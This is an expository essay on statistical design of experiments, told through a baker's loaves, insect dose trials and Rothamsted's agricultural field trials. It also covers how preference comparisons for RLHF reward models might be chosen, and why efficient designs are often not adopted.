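# Why statistically optimal data-collection designs are rarely adopted, and what that predicts for AI labs

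## What a designed experiment is, and what it means to adopt one

The design of experiments is the branch of statistics that deals with deciding, before collecting data, how many observations to make, under which conditions and in what order. Two experimenters with the same budget and equipment can learn very different amounts depending on these choices. For many common problems, statisticians can prove which plan needs the fewest observations for a given precision, under stated assumptions.

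Most people who could use such plans reportedly do not. Tanco, Viles and colleagues (2009) write in *Implementation of Design of Experiments projects in industry* that the method is common in the statistical literature but used too little in industry. Hatfield, Allison and colleagues (2016) make a similar complaint about medical trials in *Adaptive designs undertaken in clinical research*. *Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020), a guide for researchers who compare optimization algorithms, advises against the "commonly used" habit of changing one thing at a time. Free software now does the calculations, so their difficulty no longer explains the neglect. According to *Use Factorial Design To Improve Experimental Reproducibility* (2018), the logistics of running many conditions at once are usually what limits experimenters.

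These complaints come mostly from people who develop or promote the methods, so they are better evidence that those people are disappointed than of how often the methods are used. Whether statistically efficient designs are "rarely adopted" depends on which design is meant and what counts as adopting it.

### The families of design

Suppose a baker wants a taller loaf and can change three things: the oven temperature (210 or 230 °C), the rising time (one or two hours) and the amount of water in the dough (less or more).

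A one-factor-at-a-time experiment changes one condition while holding the others fixed, then moves to the next. The baker makes her usual loaf, then one in a hotter oven, one with a longer rise, and one with more water. Because loaves vary for no visible reason, she makes each of the four twice, for a total of eight. She judges each change by comparing the two loaves made that way with her two usual ones.

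A factorial design varies several conditions together, in all combinations or a chosen fraction of them. Three conditions with two settings each give eight combinations, so the baker again makes eight loaves. Four come from the hot oven and four from the cooler one, and she can compare the two averages. The same eight loaves also split evenly by rising time and by water, so she can make those comparisons too. She would need sixteen loaves to get equally precise comparisons by changing one condition at a time.

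The factorial design also shows interactions, meaning cases where the effect of one condition depends on another. Suppose, leaving water aside, that the heights come out like this:

| | One-hour rise | Two-hour rise |
|---|---|---|
| 210 °C | 10 cm | 12 cm |
| 230 °C | 11 cm | 9 cm |

The usual loaf is 10 cm tall. The hot oven alone adds 1 cm and the long rise alone adds 2 cm, so a baker who tests them separately will expect 13 cm from both together. The loaf will actually be 9 cm, because the two changes interact. Ronald Fisher, the British statistician who did the most to develop factorial experiments in agricultural research, made such interactions a main part of his case for using them. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) recounts his objection that single-factor experiments shed "no light whatever" on interactions, and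 that experimenters seldom know beforehand that their factors act independently.

A smarter baker keeps each improvement before trying the next. If she tests the oven first, she settles on 230 °C, finds that the long rise now makes the loaf worse, and stops at 11 cm. If she tests the rising time first, she ends at 12 cm, the best loaf in the table. Changing one condition at a time can therefore find the best loaf, depending on the order of the tests. *How One-Factor-at-a-Time Experimentation Can Lead to Greater Improvements* examines this with simulations built on full factorial data from five real engineering systems. In some circumstances, one-at-a-time plans that kept each gain beat orthogonal arrays (a balanced kind of factorial fraction) on average. Someone who only wants a better loaf, and doesn't need to know how much each condition contributes, may have good reason to skip the textbook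 plan.

Full factorials grow quickly, from 32 combinations for five conditions at two settings each to 1,024 for ten. A fractional factorial tests only some of the combinations. The baker could make four of her eight loaves, chosen so that every setting appears twice. *Design of Experiments (DoE) and Process Optimization* (Weissman and Anderson, 2015), a review of work by chemists who develop drug manufacturing processes, puts the saving for three factors at four experiments instead of eight. That figure is right for the precision of each comparison, but four loaves cannot separate the effect of the oven from the joint effect of rising time and water, so the saving is safe only where joint effects are small.

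Blocking deals with nuisances that the experimenter cannot remove. The baker's kitchen, for example, is warmer on some Saturdays than on others. In a randomized complete block design, every treatment appears once, in random order, in each of several fairly uniform blocks. The baker would treat each Saturday as a block and bake all four combinations of temperature and rising time that day, in random order. If a warm day affects all four loaves equally, the differences between them stay the same. Weissman and Anderson describe chemists who treat each batch of starting material as a block when one batch runs out halfway through an experiment.

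If the baker tests only two settings per condition, she can estimate whether the result rises or falls between them but can't detect a peak, and the best temperature may well lie between the two she tested. A response-surface design is a plan for fitting a curved surface that relates a result to several adjustable conditions, to find the best settings. For temperature and time, she could bake loaves at the four combinations of low and high settings, at the four combinations with one condition at its middle setting and the other at low or high, and several at the center, 220 °C and ninety minutes.

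One case in Weissman and Anderson shows how the families follow one another. Chemists at Merck wanted to remove a protecting group (a temporary chemical shield) from a candidate antiviral drug. They first ran all sixteen combinations of water, temperature, time and acid, plus three runs at the center. The center runs gave the highest yields, a sign of curvature, so the chemists fixed temperature and time and ran eleven more reactions with water and acid at three settings each. Yield was highest at 2% water but dropped sharply below that, so they chose 4% for large-scale work, accepting a slightly lower yield for safety. The yield of the whole two-step process rose from about 65% to about 85%, though some of the gain came from the separate discovery that a different protecting group had been causing the losses.

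Now suppose the baker has flour for only seven loaves, and wet dough left for two hours spills out of the tin, so no standard plan fits. An optimal design is a plan computed to maximize a stated measure of information under an assumed statistical model. The baker, or her software, lists every loaf she could make, writes down a formula for how height might depend on the conditions, and searches for the seven loaves that would let her estimate the formula most precisely. The most common measure gives D-optimal designs, which minimize the joint uncertainty about the formula's unknown numbers. If the true relation has a bend that the formula leaves out, even the optimal seven loaves may not reveal it.

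In an adaptive design, results so far determine what the experimenter observes next. The baker might make four loaves, then bake the next three under conditions close to those that produced the tallest. Medicine uses the term more strictly. *Missing steps in a staircase*, a study of the views of people involved in clinical trials, defines an adaptive design as one in which investigators make planned changes as outcome data come in, without damaging the trial's validity. One such change is stopping early once the evidence suffices.

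These families serve different purposes. NIST's *How do you select an experimental design?*, a page from the engineering handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends randomized blocks for drawing a conclusion about one important factor among several, fractional factorial designs for picking out the few factors that matter among many, and response-surface designs for finding the best settings. An experimenter who never uses a response-surface design may never have needed to find the best settings. The page also advises planning somewhat fewer runs than the budget permits, because some runs will go wrong and others will be needed to check for curvature.

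### Preference data, reward models and RLHF

Training language models involves the same choice among possible observations. Here each observation is a rater's judgment of which of two or more model responses is better, and records of these judgments are called preference data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public preference dataset. Asked who the South African president was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer.

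Developers collect comparisons because people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. They then use the comparisons to train a reward model, which scores responses. Often this is a language model whose final layer the developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. The standard statistical assumption, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, ties scores to choices. If two responses to the same prompt have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

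1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

Equal scores give an even chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Some newer methods need the comparisons just as much but train the language model on them directly, without a separate reward model.

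Somebody therefore has to decide which comparisons to buy. Ten thousand prompts with eight candidate responses each contain 280,000 possible pairs, so a developer who can pay for 20,000 ratings will leave more than nine pairs in ten unrated. Random selection chooses prompts and response pairs without computing how informative each rating would be, while active preference selection uses such a measure. Liu and colleagues treat the problem as adaptive experimental design, which involves choosing both which pairs to show and which raters to ask. Rating a pair adds little information when the result is already predictable, as it is once a reward model has learned to rank the Ramaphosa answer far above the other.

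A near-even split among raters is harder to interpret. The two responses may be equally good, or the raters may want different things, but the basic model assumes that all raters have the same preferences.

### What counts as adoption

Writers on innovation use the word "adoption" in at least two senses. Everett Rogers, the sociologist whose 1962 book *Diffusion of Innovations* shaped the field, defined it in a later edition as "full use of an innovation as the best course of action available" (quoted in Trahan (2024), *Diffusion of innovations*). Health-services researchers often require less. Under their standard definition, given in *Ten years of implementation outcomes research*, an intention or initial decision to use something counts as adoption. For what comes later, they use the terms "penetration" (the number of people an intervention reaches divided by the number eligible) and "sustainability"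 (whether use lasts).

Adopting a design here means using it routinely in the experiments it suits, which is close to Rogers's sense of the word. A baker who has read about factorial designs is aware of them. If she once made the eight loaves, she has tried one. She has adopted the method only if she uses it for most new recipes that have several conditions to vary. Rogers's last stage, confirmation, comes between a trial and a habit. UF/IFAS, the University of Florida's agricultural extension service, describes it as the decision to continue or discontinue use.

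An innovation can spread quickly and almost completely. Ryan and Gross's *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities* traces a seed that left the experimental stage around 1927 and was in nearly universal use among Iowa farmers a little over ten years later. Some farmers still planted it a decade or more before others. A farmer can see a neighbor's taller corn from the road, but the gain from a better experimental plan is harder to see because it consists mostly of experiments that nobody had to run.

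### How to measure adoption, and how each measure misleads

The most direct evidence of adoption is a record made for some other purpose. Early diffusion research relied on what adopters remembered. James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel improved on this in their study of how doctors took up the antibiotic tetracycline by collecting pharmacies' prescription records alongside the doctors' own answers, according to the open textbook from Saylor Academy. For experimental designs, the nearest equivalents are the archives of research stations and the public registers of clinical trials, which Hatfield and colleagues searched for adaptive designs. A searcher can find a design in such records only if somebody described it in recognizable terms, and most industrial experiments are never entered in a public register.

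Counts of published studies are easier to get. Weissman and Anderson counted the papers using designed experiments in one process-chemistry journal and found that the average rose from 6.0 a year in 2003–2007 to 14.7 in 2008–2013. They may be right that this reflects wider use. But the count doesn't measure what share of the experiments that would have benefited from a design used one. Also, in 2002 the journal's editor had publicly urged industry to use the method more, which may have attracted such papers to the journal.

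Publication counts can understate or overstate how widely designed experiments are used. Companies leave much of their experimental work unpublished, so counts can miss routine users. *Attitudes and opinions regarding confirmatory adaptive clinical trials* reports less widespread adoption of adaptive designs in universities than in the drug and device industries, so counting only academic trials would understate their use. But a published example may be the only designed experiment its authors ever ran. In The Analytical Scientist's *enlightened experimental design*, one practitioner was willing to bet that many people who publish such case studies still change one factor at a time by default. Papers about a method are even weaker evidence that people use it. Grieve (2011), in *Adaptive designs*, noted a very large number of methodological publications on adaptive trials and very few actual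 examples in the medical literature.

Surveys can reach unpublished work, but their answers depend heavily on the question. In *Robust design methodology* (2003), a telephone survey of Swedish manufacturers, 53% of companies used design of experiments "to some extent", which could include a company that ran one trial years ago. Only 17% used robust design methodology, a related approach to making products insensitive to variation. *Use and knowledge of robust design methodology* (2003) gives the same 17% and adds that 28% of firms were familiar with the approach, so most firms that knew of it used it. The two articles are probably not independent evidence, because the first had an 83% response rate from 105 companies, or about 87 responses, and the second covers 87 companies.

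People may also overstate their own good practice. Adams et al. (1999) looked for substantial over-estimation in medicine by comparing self-reported adherence to guidelines with more objective measures.

Company documents provide the closest view of what people actually do. *Practices of Robust Design Methodology in Practice* (2011) combined internal papers, interviews and e-mail from a medium-sized Swedish maker of household products that actively promoted robust design. A survey would have counted the firm as a user because it ran designed experiments, but the way it ran them contributed little to making its products more robust. However, researchers can see such documents only when a company gives them access, and one firm cannot represent an industry.

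No single measure shows conclusively whether a design has been adopted, and the evidence is most convincing when several measures give the same result for the same design in the same field. We can then use the historical record to ask which designs became routine, what the places that adopted them had in common, and whether AI labs work under the same conditions when they decide which responses people should rate.

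## What the theory promises and what it assumes

The case for designed experiments starts with arithmetic on the baker's eight loaves. Suppose the heights of loaves made in exactly the same way have variance σ². The average of *n* such loaves has variance σ²/*n*, and the variance of the difference between two separate averages is the sum of their variances.

When the baker changes one condition at a time, she compares two loaves with two others, so each estimated effect has variance σ²/2 + σ²/2 = σ². In the factorial design, she compares four loaves with four others, so the variance is σ²/4 + σ²/4 = σ²/2. To match that by changing one condition at a time, she needs sixteen loaves, a number also given by Stat-Ease, which sells experimental-design software. She can reduce this to fifteen by baking her usual loaf six times and each altered loaf three times, because every comparison uses the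 usual loaf.

The gain grows with the number of conditions. For *k* conditions at two settings each, a one-factor-at-a-time experiment with equal repetition needs (*k* + 1)/2 times as many runs as a full factorial. With two conditions, it needs six runs instead of four, and Anderson and Whitcomb's *Two Level Factorial Design* gives the same figures. With seven conditions, it needs four times as many. But halving the variance reduces the standard error by only about 29%. If the baker's loaves typically vary by 1 cm, the standard error of each effect falls from 1 cm to 0.71 cm. This improvement matters if a hotter oven adds 1 cm, but hardly matters if it adds 5 cm.

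### What the baker means by an effect

Whether she gets this saving depends on what she wants to know. Frank Yates, Fisher's colleague at the Rothamsted agricultural station in England, defined the main effect of a factor as its average effect over all the settings of the other factors. If the factors do not interact, this average equals the effect of changing that factor in the usual recipe, and the factorial estimates it with half the variance.

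If the factors do interact, the oven's average effect differs from its effect in the baker's usual recipe. When the oven's effect depends on the rise time, she can estimate it for a one-hour rise from only four of the eight loaves, so the variance is σ², the same as if she had changed one thing at a time. If the effect also depends on the water, she must compare one loaf with one other to learn about her usual recipe, and the variance is 2σ². Changing one thing at a time would then have answered this narrow question better.

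Fisher thought that question was too narrow. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* reports that he considered a "wider inductive basis" the most important advantage of factorials. A baker who has tried the hot oven with long and short rises, and with wet and dry dough, has more reason to expect it to help with next month's recipe.

The same review describes ISIS-2, a trial that randomized 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks to aspirin, streptokinase (a clot-dissolving drug), both or neither. The investigators wanted to estimate the effect of each drug given alone. By assuming that neither drug altered the effect of the other, they could use all the patients to estimate both effects. A trial with three equal groups (aspirin, streptokinase and neither) would have needed about 25,800 patients for the same precision. The investigators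 reported that the effects on vascular deaths "appeared to be additive", which supports the assumption.

In other problems, the experimenter most needs to find the interaction. A worked example in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) compares two ways of deciding which factors belong in a safety model. The one-factor-at-a-time experiment identified two factors. A slightly smaller factorial experiment, with 96 runs, gave confidence intervals about a third narrower. It also identified a third factor, which the first experiment had missed and which interacted with one of the others.

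### Measuring the information in a plan

The baker needs a more general measure if she wants to compare plans that don't have the symmetry of a factorial. Suppose she varies only the oven temperature and codes it as *x*, with −1 for 210 °C, 0 for 220 °C and +1 for 230 °C. She assumes that height follows a quadratic curve:

height = β₀ + β₁*x* + β₂*x*² + random variation.

Each run at temperature *x* tells her about the three coefficients through the list of terms that multiply them, *f*(*x*) = (1, *x*, *x*²). If a plan puts a share *w*ᵢ of the runs at temperature *x*ᵢ, its information matrix is

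*M* = Σ *w*ᵢ *f*(*x*ᵢ) *f*(*x*ᵢ)ᵀ.

With *N* runs, the variances and covariances of the estimated coefficients are the entries of (σ²/*N*) *M*⁻¹, so more information means less uncertainty. The formula doesn't depend on the heights of the loaves, so she can calculate how precise an experiment will be before she bakes anything.

To rank plans, she needs a single number, and D-optimality uses the determinant of the matrix *M*. The sets of coefficient values that fit the data reasonably well form an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to 1/√det *M*, so a D-optimal plan makes this volume as small as possible. If she fits a straight line, leaving out the *x*² term, the determinant is the variance of the chosen temperatures, so the best plan puts half the loaves at 210 °C and half at 230 °C.

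The D-efficiency of a plan compares its determinant with the best available:

efficiency = (det *M* / det *M*\*)^(1/*p*),

where *M*\* belongs to the D-optimal plan and *p* is the number of coefficients. The power 1/*p* converts the ratio into a number of runs. As Atkinson and Woods (2015), in *Designs for Generalized Linear Models*, explain, a plan with 50% efficiency needs twice as many runs as the optimal one for the same precision.

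### How to recognize the best plan, and how little it may gain

For the quadratic, the D-optimal plan puts a third of the runs at each of −1, 0 and 1. *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems* (Kiefer and Wolfowitz, 1960) gives a short test that lets the baker confirm this without comparing the plan with infinitely many others.

The test uses the uncertainty of predictions. The variance of the predicted height at temperature *x* is σ²/*N* times

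*d*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)ᵀ *M*⁻¹ *f*(*x*).

The average of *d* over a plan's own runs always equals *p*, so the largest value of *d* can never be below *p*. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that a plan is D-optimal exactly when this largest value equals *p*. They also proved that such a plan makes the worst prediction in the range as precise as possible. The same plan is therefore best both for estimating the coefficients jointly and for guarding against a bad prediction.

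For the three-point plan, *d*(*x*) is 3 − 4.5*x*²(1 − *x*²). Between −1 and 1 this never exceeds 3, the number of coefficients, so the plan is optimal. The Danish statistician Kirstine Smith had already found it in 1918 by minimizing the largest prediction variance. In the lecture slides *Randomisation, Replication, Response Surfaces and Rosemary*, Atkinson calls her paper 35 years ahead of its time. When a plan fails the test, the experimenter can improve it by adding a run where *d* is largest, and software can repeat that step until the plan is close to optimal.

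The theorem applies to the share of runs assigned to each point, which real experiments can only approximate. Atkinson notes that with four runs for a quadratic, the D-optimal plan repeats one of its three points, while the plan with the smallest worst-case variance uses four different points.

Suppose the baker instead spreads her loaves equally over five temperatures, 210, 215, 220, 225 and 230 °C. The determinant is 0.0875, against 0.1481 for the optimal plan, and the cube root of the ratio is 0.84, so she needs about 119 loaves to match 100 in the optimal plan. Her plan is less efficient for the worst predictions, which are at the ends of the range. There *d* is 4.43 instead of 3, an efficiency of 68%.

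In return, the five-temperature plan lets her find out if the quadratic is wrong. A quadratic curve can pass exactly through any three averages, so the three-temperature plan can never produce evidence against it. Suppose the true heights match the fitted curve at 210, 220 and 230 °C, but are 1.5 cm above it at 215 °C and 1.5 cm below it at 225 °C. The three-temperature plan will miss this however many loaves she bakes, while the five-temperature plan will reveal it once she has baked enough. Atkinson and Woods note that, in general, a plan with only as many distinct conditions as the model has coefficients leaves no way to check the model.

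Standard plans are often closer to the optimum than this. For a quadratic surface in two factors, experimenters often run all nine combinations of three settings per factor. Atkinson gives this plan a D-efficiency of 97.4%, so replacing it with a computed optimum saves fewer than three runs in a hundred.

### When the best plan depends on the answer

In the examples so far, the experimenter could find the optimal plan without knowing the coefficients. That stops being true when the outcome is a yes or a no. Suppose a toxicologist gives groups of insects different doses of a poison and counts the deaths. The usual logistic model is

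log(μ / (1 − μ)) = θ₀ + θ₁*x*,

where μ is the probability of death at dose *x* and θ₁ determines how steeply the curve rises. Each insect contributes information in proportion to μ(1 − μ). This weight is 0.25 at a dose that kills half the insects but only 0.01 at a dose that kills 99%, where the toxicologist could have guessed the result. She can't give every insect the half-lethal dose, though, because a single dose would not show how steep the curve is.

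Atkinson and Woods derive the D-optimal compromise, which gives half the insects a dose that kills 17.6% of them and the other half a dose that kills 82.4%. The toxicologist can't identify those doses without already knowing the curve she is trying to estimate. *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models*, another review, says that using such a plan requires good initial estimates.

Atkinson and Woods calculated the price of a bad guess. In their example the experimenter knows the half-lethal dose but may be wrong about the steepness θ₁:

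| True steepness | Plan made for 0.5 | Plan made for 1 | Plan made for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 75% | 42% |
| 1 | 58% | 100% | 75% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% | 100% |

An experimenter who plans for a steepness of 0.5 when the truth is 2 gets an efficiency of only 5.7%, and would need more than seventeen times as many insects to match the optimal plan's precision. The doses are so far apart that nearly all the insects survive one and nearly all die from the other. Planning for 2 when the truth is 0.5 gives an efficiency of 42%. Somebody unsure of the curve should therefore place the doses closer together than would be optimal for their best guess, or use several doses. In a classic 1935 experiment, Chester Bliss exposed groups of about 60 beetles to eight doses of an insecticide, whereas the D-optimal plan would use two.

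The best measurement points also depend on the shape of the curve. Karvanen, in *Experimental Designs for Binary Data in Switching Measurements on Superconducting Josephson Junctions*, uses an asymmetric S-shaped curve instead of the logistic. The two best points then lie at response probabilities of about 0.23 and 0.93.

The difficulty is smaller when the factors have modest effects. Atkinson and Woods give an example with two factors in which the response probability ranges from 12% to 88%. The D-optimal plan uses the same four combinations as an ordinary factorial, with 20% of the runs at each of two corners and 30% at each of the others. By the efficiency formula, an experimenter who simply divides the runs equally gets about 99%. (The Bradley–Terry–Luce model of preferences is a logistic curve too, so how much a rating teaches depends on scores that nobody knows beforehand.)

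### The dispute over bias and criteria

All these calculations assume that the model is true. George Box, the British statistician who had helped develop response-surface designs in the chemical industry, thought this was the wrong starting point. In *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, Box and Draper (1959) proposed assuming instead that the model "is always to some extent incorrect".

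They considered an experimenter who fits a straight line between −1 and 1 when the true relation is slightly curved. The average squared error of the fitted line is the sum of variance, which comes from random variation, and squared bias, which comes from fitting the wrong shape. They then asked how far from the center the runs should lie, in root-mean-square distance.

If only variance matters, the runs should lie as far out as possible, even beyond the range of interest. If only bias matters, the best distance is 0.58. It rises to 0.62 when variance and bias contribute equally, and only to 0.72 when variance contributes four times as much. Box and Draper concluded that an experimenter who has to simplify might do better to ignore random variation than bias.

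Their formula also gives the error of the D-optimal plan for a straight line, which puts half the runs at each end. When variance and bias contribute equally to the best plan's average squared error, the D-optimal plan's error is more than three times as large. With sixteen loaves that typically vary by 1 cm, this happens when the middle of the true curve is only about 1.1 cm above the straight line joining its ends. If the relation really is straight, pulling the runs in to 0.62 gives 40% more error than the D-optimal plan. Doubling the number of runs halves the variance but does not change the bias, so the objection becomes stronger as experiments get larger.

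How often experimenters face this much bias is a matter of judgment. Box and Draper thought a sensible experimenter would choose a model for which the two errors were about equal, but admitted this idea was "not very precise".

Box also objected to the criteria used to judge designs. By 1982 he had coined the term "alphabetic optimality" for the growing family of D-, A-, E- and G-optimal designs, and he doubted its usefulness for response-surface work, according to Myers, Khuri and Carter (1986), in *Response Surface Methodology*. The criteria measure different kinds of precision, so a design's efficiency can depend heavily on which one is used. If there are no interactions, the baker's one-at-a-time plan for three factors has a D-efficiency of 71% relative to the factorial. Its efficiency is 40% by A-optimality, which adds up the separate variances of the coefficients, and 50% for the effect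 of any one factor.

Experimenters also have aims that none of these lettered criteria covers. Box and Draper wanted a plan that would let them check the model, avoid an excessive number of runs, divide easily into blocks, and serve as the core of a larger plan if the model proved inadequate. In *Statistics as a Catalyst to Learning by Scientific Method Part II* (1999), Box added that computing an optimal design requires knowing the important variables, the region of interest and the form of the relationship. He wrote that most investigators hope to learn these from their experiments.

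Jack Kiefer, the theory's main developer, had answered part of this in 1975. Myers and colleagues report that he gave examples in which guarding against bias sacrificed too much precision. They add that the bias criterion protects only against the error the experimenter has specified. Someone who fits a line and guards against a quadratic may still find that the true curve has a sudden step. But Kiefer also wrote that "no single simple prescription" could be expected to produce satisfactory designs in most applications, and Box agreed.

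### Repairs, and what they require

Later theory covers much of what Box found missing. When the best plan depends on unknown coefficients, a Bayesian experimenter assigns probabilities to their possible values and chooses the plan that does best on average. A more cautious experimenter chooses the plan with the highest worst-case efficiency. Of the toxicologist's three plans, that is the one designed for a steepness of 1, whose efficiency never falls below 58%. Atkinson and Woods warn that the cautious approach can give too much weight to extreme values that hardly anyone expects.

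Experimenters with two aims can either require a minimum efficiency for one and then do as well as possible on the other, or maximize a weighted average of the two. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes Cook and Wong's result that, under fairly general conditions, varying the weight in the second approach gives the same plans as the first.

The baker can apply the same idea by hand. With twenty loaves, she could bake six at each end of the temperature range, four in the middle and two at each of the temperatures halfway between. This plan has a D-efficiency of 94% and lets her check whether the quadratic fits. It keeps most of the protection of the earlier five-temperature plan but loses only about a third as much efficiency. Such a plan is called model-robust because it remains useful if the assumed curve is somewhat wrong.

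Sequential design deals with ignorance more directly. The experimenter starts with a guess, makes one or a few runs of the plan that would be best if the guess were right, re-estimates the curve and repeats. A toxicologist who badly misjudges the curve's steepness then wastes the first few groups of insects rather than the whole budget. But the results must arrive soon enough to guide the next runs. Box wanted to go further and let investigators add factors, drop others and move to new regions as they learned. He thought no mathematical theorem could cover that process, because different investigators would take different paths.

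Some versions of optimal design now account for uncertainty about the model, so the objection that it ignores this uncertainty no longer applies to the whole theory. But each of these versions requires the experimenter either to specify more, such as probabilities, a weight or a list of rival models, or to do repeated rounds of work. People who find a standard plan troublesome are unlikely to find these easier.

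### When the saving survives

The largest saving comes from replacing a one-factor-at-a-time experiment with a factorial one, and it requires only fairly weak assumptions. The experimenter has to either care about average effects or have reason to expect small interactions, and the random variation has to be large enough for extra precision to change a decision. The experimenter doesn't have to compute an optimal design to get this saving.

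Going from a good standard plan to a computed optimal one usually gains much less. Saving 2.6 runs in a hundred is worth $52,000 if a run costs $20,000, but only $130 if a run costs $50, which would not pay for much of a statistician's time. The gain can also be much larger where standard plans don't fit. Atkinson describes a photographic experiment in which some combinations of settings were impossible, leaving an irregular region with twenty candidate conditions. The computed 20-run plan used only eight of them, repeating some, and he doubts that anyone could find a good plan for such a region without an algorithm.

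Ignoring an optimal design may therefore be rational. The model it assumes may be doubtful, the standard plan may be nearly as good, or the effect may be so large that a crude comparison will find it. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for computer engineers, calls even the one-factor-at-a-time experiment the right starting point for people with many parameters and limited time. That method is much harder to justify as the whole of an expensive experiment on factors that probably interact. If experimenters respond to these incentives, factorials and other standard plans should have spread widely wherever runs are expensive and results are noisy, and computed optimal designs mainly where no standard plan fits.

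## How designed field trials spread in agriculture, and where they stopped

Field trials are expensive, and their results are noisy. A trial usually ties up land and labor for a whole season, and two plots a few yards apart can yield differently under the same treatment. If experimenters respond to incentives, agriculture should have adopted standard designs early and thoroughly, and for the most part it did. But most agricultural researchers then kept using one simple randomized layout, even as statisticians developed more efficient ones.

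### What Rothamsted built

John Russell, the director of Rothamsted, hired Fisher in October 1919 to get more information out of the station's crop and weather records, which went back to the nineteenth century. The temporary post became permanent in 1920, and Fisher got his own department. *The emergence of modern statistics in agricultural science* (Parolini, 2014) uses the station's archives to show how much labor, equipment and authority the new methods came to need.

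Fisher's main tool for analyzing trials, the analysis of variance, divides the variation in yields into parts due to the treatments, differences between blocks, and chance. It requires adding up many squared numbers. Fisher worked with a rented calculating machine until 1921 or 1922, when he acquired a Millionaire, an expensive motor-driven model that multiplied directly instead of by repeated addition. He had only one or two assistant statisticians at a time, plus a handful of "human computers", mostly women without a university education who did calculations for modest pay. The most complex designs took weeks or months to analyze, and the results of most trials arrived at the same time of year.

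From 1924 the statisticians also helped plan Rothamsted's trials through a new Field Plots Committee. Fisher and his assistants sat on it with the director, the farm manager and the scientists in charge of the fields. In 1926 the committee arranged for Fisher to see proposed designs before its meetings, and in 1927 the department took custody of the station's records. By the late 1920s the committee was planning all the annual trials as randomized blocks or Latin squares (square layouts in which every treatment appears once in each row and once in each column), so individual scientists no longer had to choose the new designs themselves. Only the long-term experiments kept their old layouts.

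The station accepted all this because its trials became more precise. In 1929 it put their precision at 2% to 4%, while traditional trials rarely did better than 10%. This mattered because a 5% change in gross yield could decide whether a farmer made a profit. Some of the improvement came from spending more, since the new trials needed more plots. In 1937 Rothamsted had to limit how many it used in its annual experiments.

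Other researchers could use the methods without a department like Fisher's, because he published tables that saved them some of the calculation. He and his first assistant, Winifred Mackenzie, calculated the tables in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (1925) for fixed levels of probability, so a reader could use them to check whether a result passed the 5% threshold. *Principles and Practice* (1935), a manual of field experimentation, reprinted the two main tables with his permission. By 1963 the publisher had sold 36,000 copies of the English edition of *Statistical Methods* and 32,500 of *The Design of Experiments*.

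Visits to Fisher's department are more informative than book sales, which are better evidence of awareness than of use. Between 1922 and 1933, over fifty people came to learn his methods. They came from Guinness, Imperial Chemical Industries, cotton research institutes, and agricultural departments in Uganda, Ceylon, Brazil and elsewhere. They brought problems from their own work, helped to analyze Rothamsted's data and took the methods home. Parolini considers these visitors one reason the methods succeeded so quickly, but notes that the botanist Edgar Anderson did not use the methods after his visit.

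### Several questions in one field

In *The arrangement of field experiments*, Fisher (1926) set out to separate making a trial more precise from getting a valid estimate of the error that remains, two aims that experimenters had confused. Blocking makes a trial more precise, while randomization makes the error estimate valid, because if chance decides which plot gets which treatment, differences in soil are no more likely to favor one treatment than another.

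Fisher also rejected the common maxim that an experimenter should ask nature one question at a time. In most fertilizer trials, he argued, people mainly want to know the effects of single factors, such as adding phosphate. A factorial trial can measure several of these effects on the same plots. *Field experiments of factorial design* (Wishart, 1938) describes an early example from 1928 at Woburn, Rothamsted's associated farm. The experimenters applied nitrogen, potash and phosphate in all eight combinations and repeated each four times.

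The drawback is that a block containing all eight combinations covers more ground than a block of two or three plots, so its soil varies more. Some critics argued that factorial trials lost efficiency. Yates, who succeeded Fisher as head of the department, took the objection seriously and devoted part of a 1935 paper to the gains that agricultural trials could realistically expect.

One remedy is confounding, which gives up information about minor interactions to keep blocks small. Suppose a trial tests nitrogen, potash and phosphate, and each block has room for only four plots. The experimenter puts the plots that receive one fertilizer or all three in one block, and those that receive none or two in another. Each block then has two plots with nitrogen and two without, so a difference in fertility between the blocks doesn't distort the estimate for nitrogen. The same is true of potash and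 phosphate. But the experimenter can't distinguish the joint interaction of all three fertilizers from the difference between the blocks.

### The half-drill strip

*The resisted rise of randomisation in experimental design* (Berry, 2015) describes the cool reception of randomized trials at the University of Cambridge and the nearby National Institute of Agricultural Botany (NIAB), which tested new crop varieties for farmers. NIAB used a method called the half-drill strip for its largest trials from the 1920s through the 1930s, continuing for at least a decade after randomized trials arrived.

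The method needed only an ordinary seed drill with a partition down the middle of its seed box. The experimenter filled one half with a familiar variety as the control (A) and the other with a new variety (B). A horse or tractor pulled the drill to the end of the field, turned and came back alongside the first strips, so the strips ran AB BA AB BA across the field.

This order gives the control the first and fourth strips and the new variety the second and third, so if fertility rises steadily from strip to strip, both grow in equally good soil on average. NIAB repeated its trials at several stations for at least three years and reported each variety's yield as a percentage of the control's, such as 115% ± 2.5%. The ± figure was the probable error, about two-thirds of a standard deviation. NIAB took a difference seriously if it exceeded three probable errors, or about two standard deviations,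 which is very close to Fisher's 5% threshold.

William Sealy Gosset, a Guinness statistician who published as "Student", had worked out the reasoning in 1911 and then developed the method with Edwin Beaven, a barley breeder and maltster. Gosset pointed out that neighboring plots tend to have similar soil, so an experimenter should place the varieties to be compared side by side. A random draw can instead group the plots of one treatment together. In an example that Fisher himself published, all the plots with one fertilizer had landed in the middle of a block. Fisher accepted such "bad" arrangements in exchange for a valid estimate of error.

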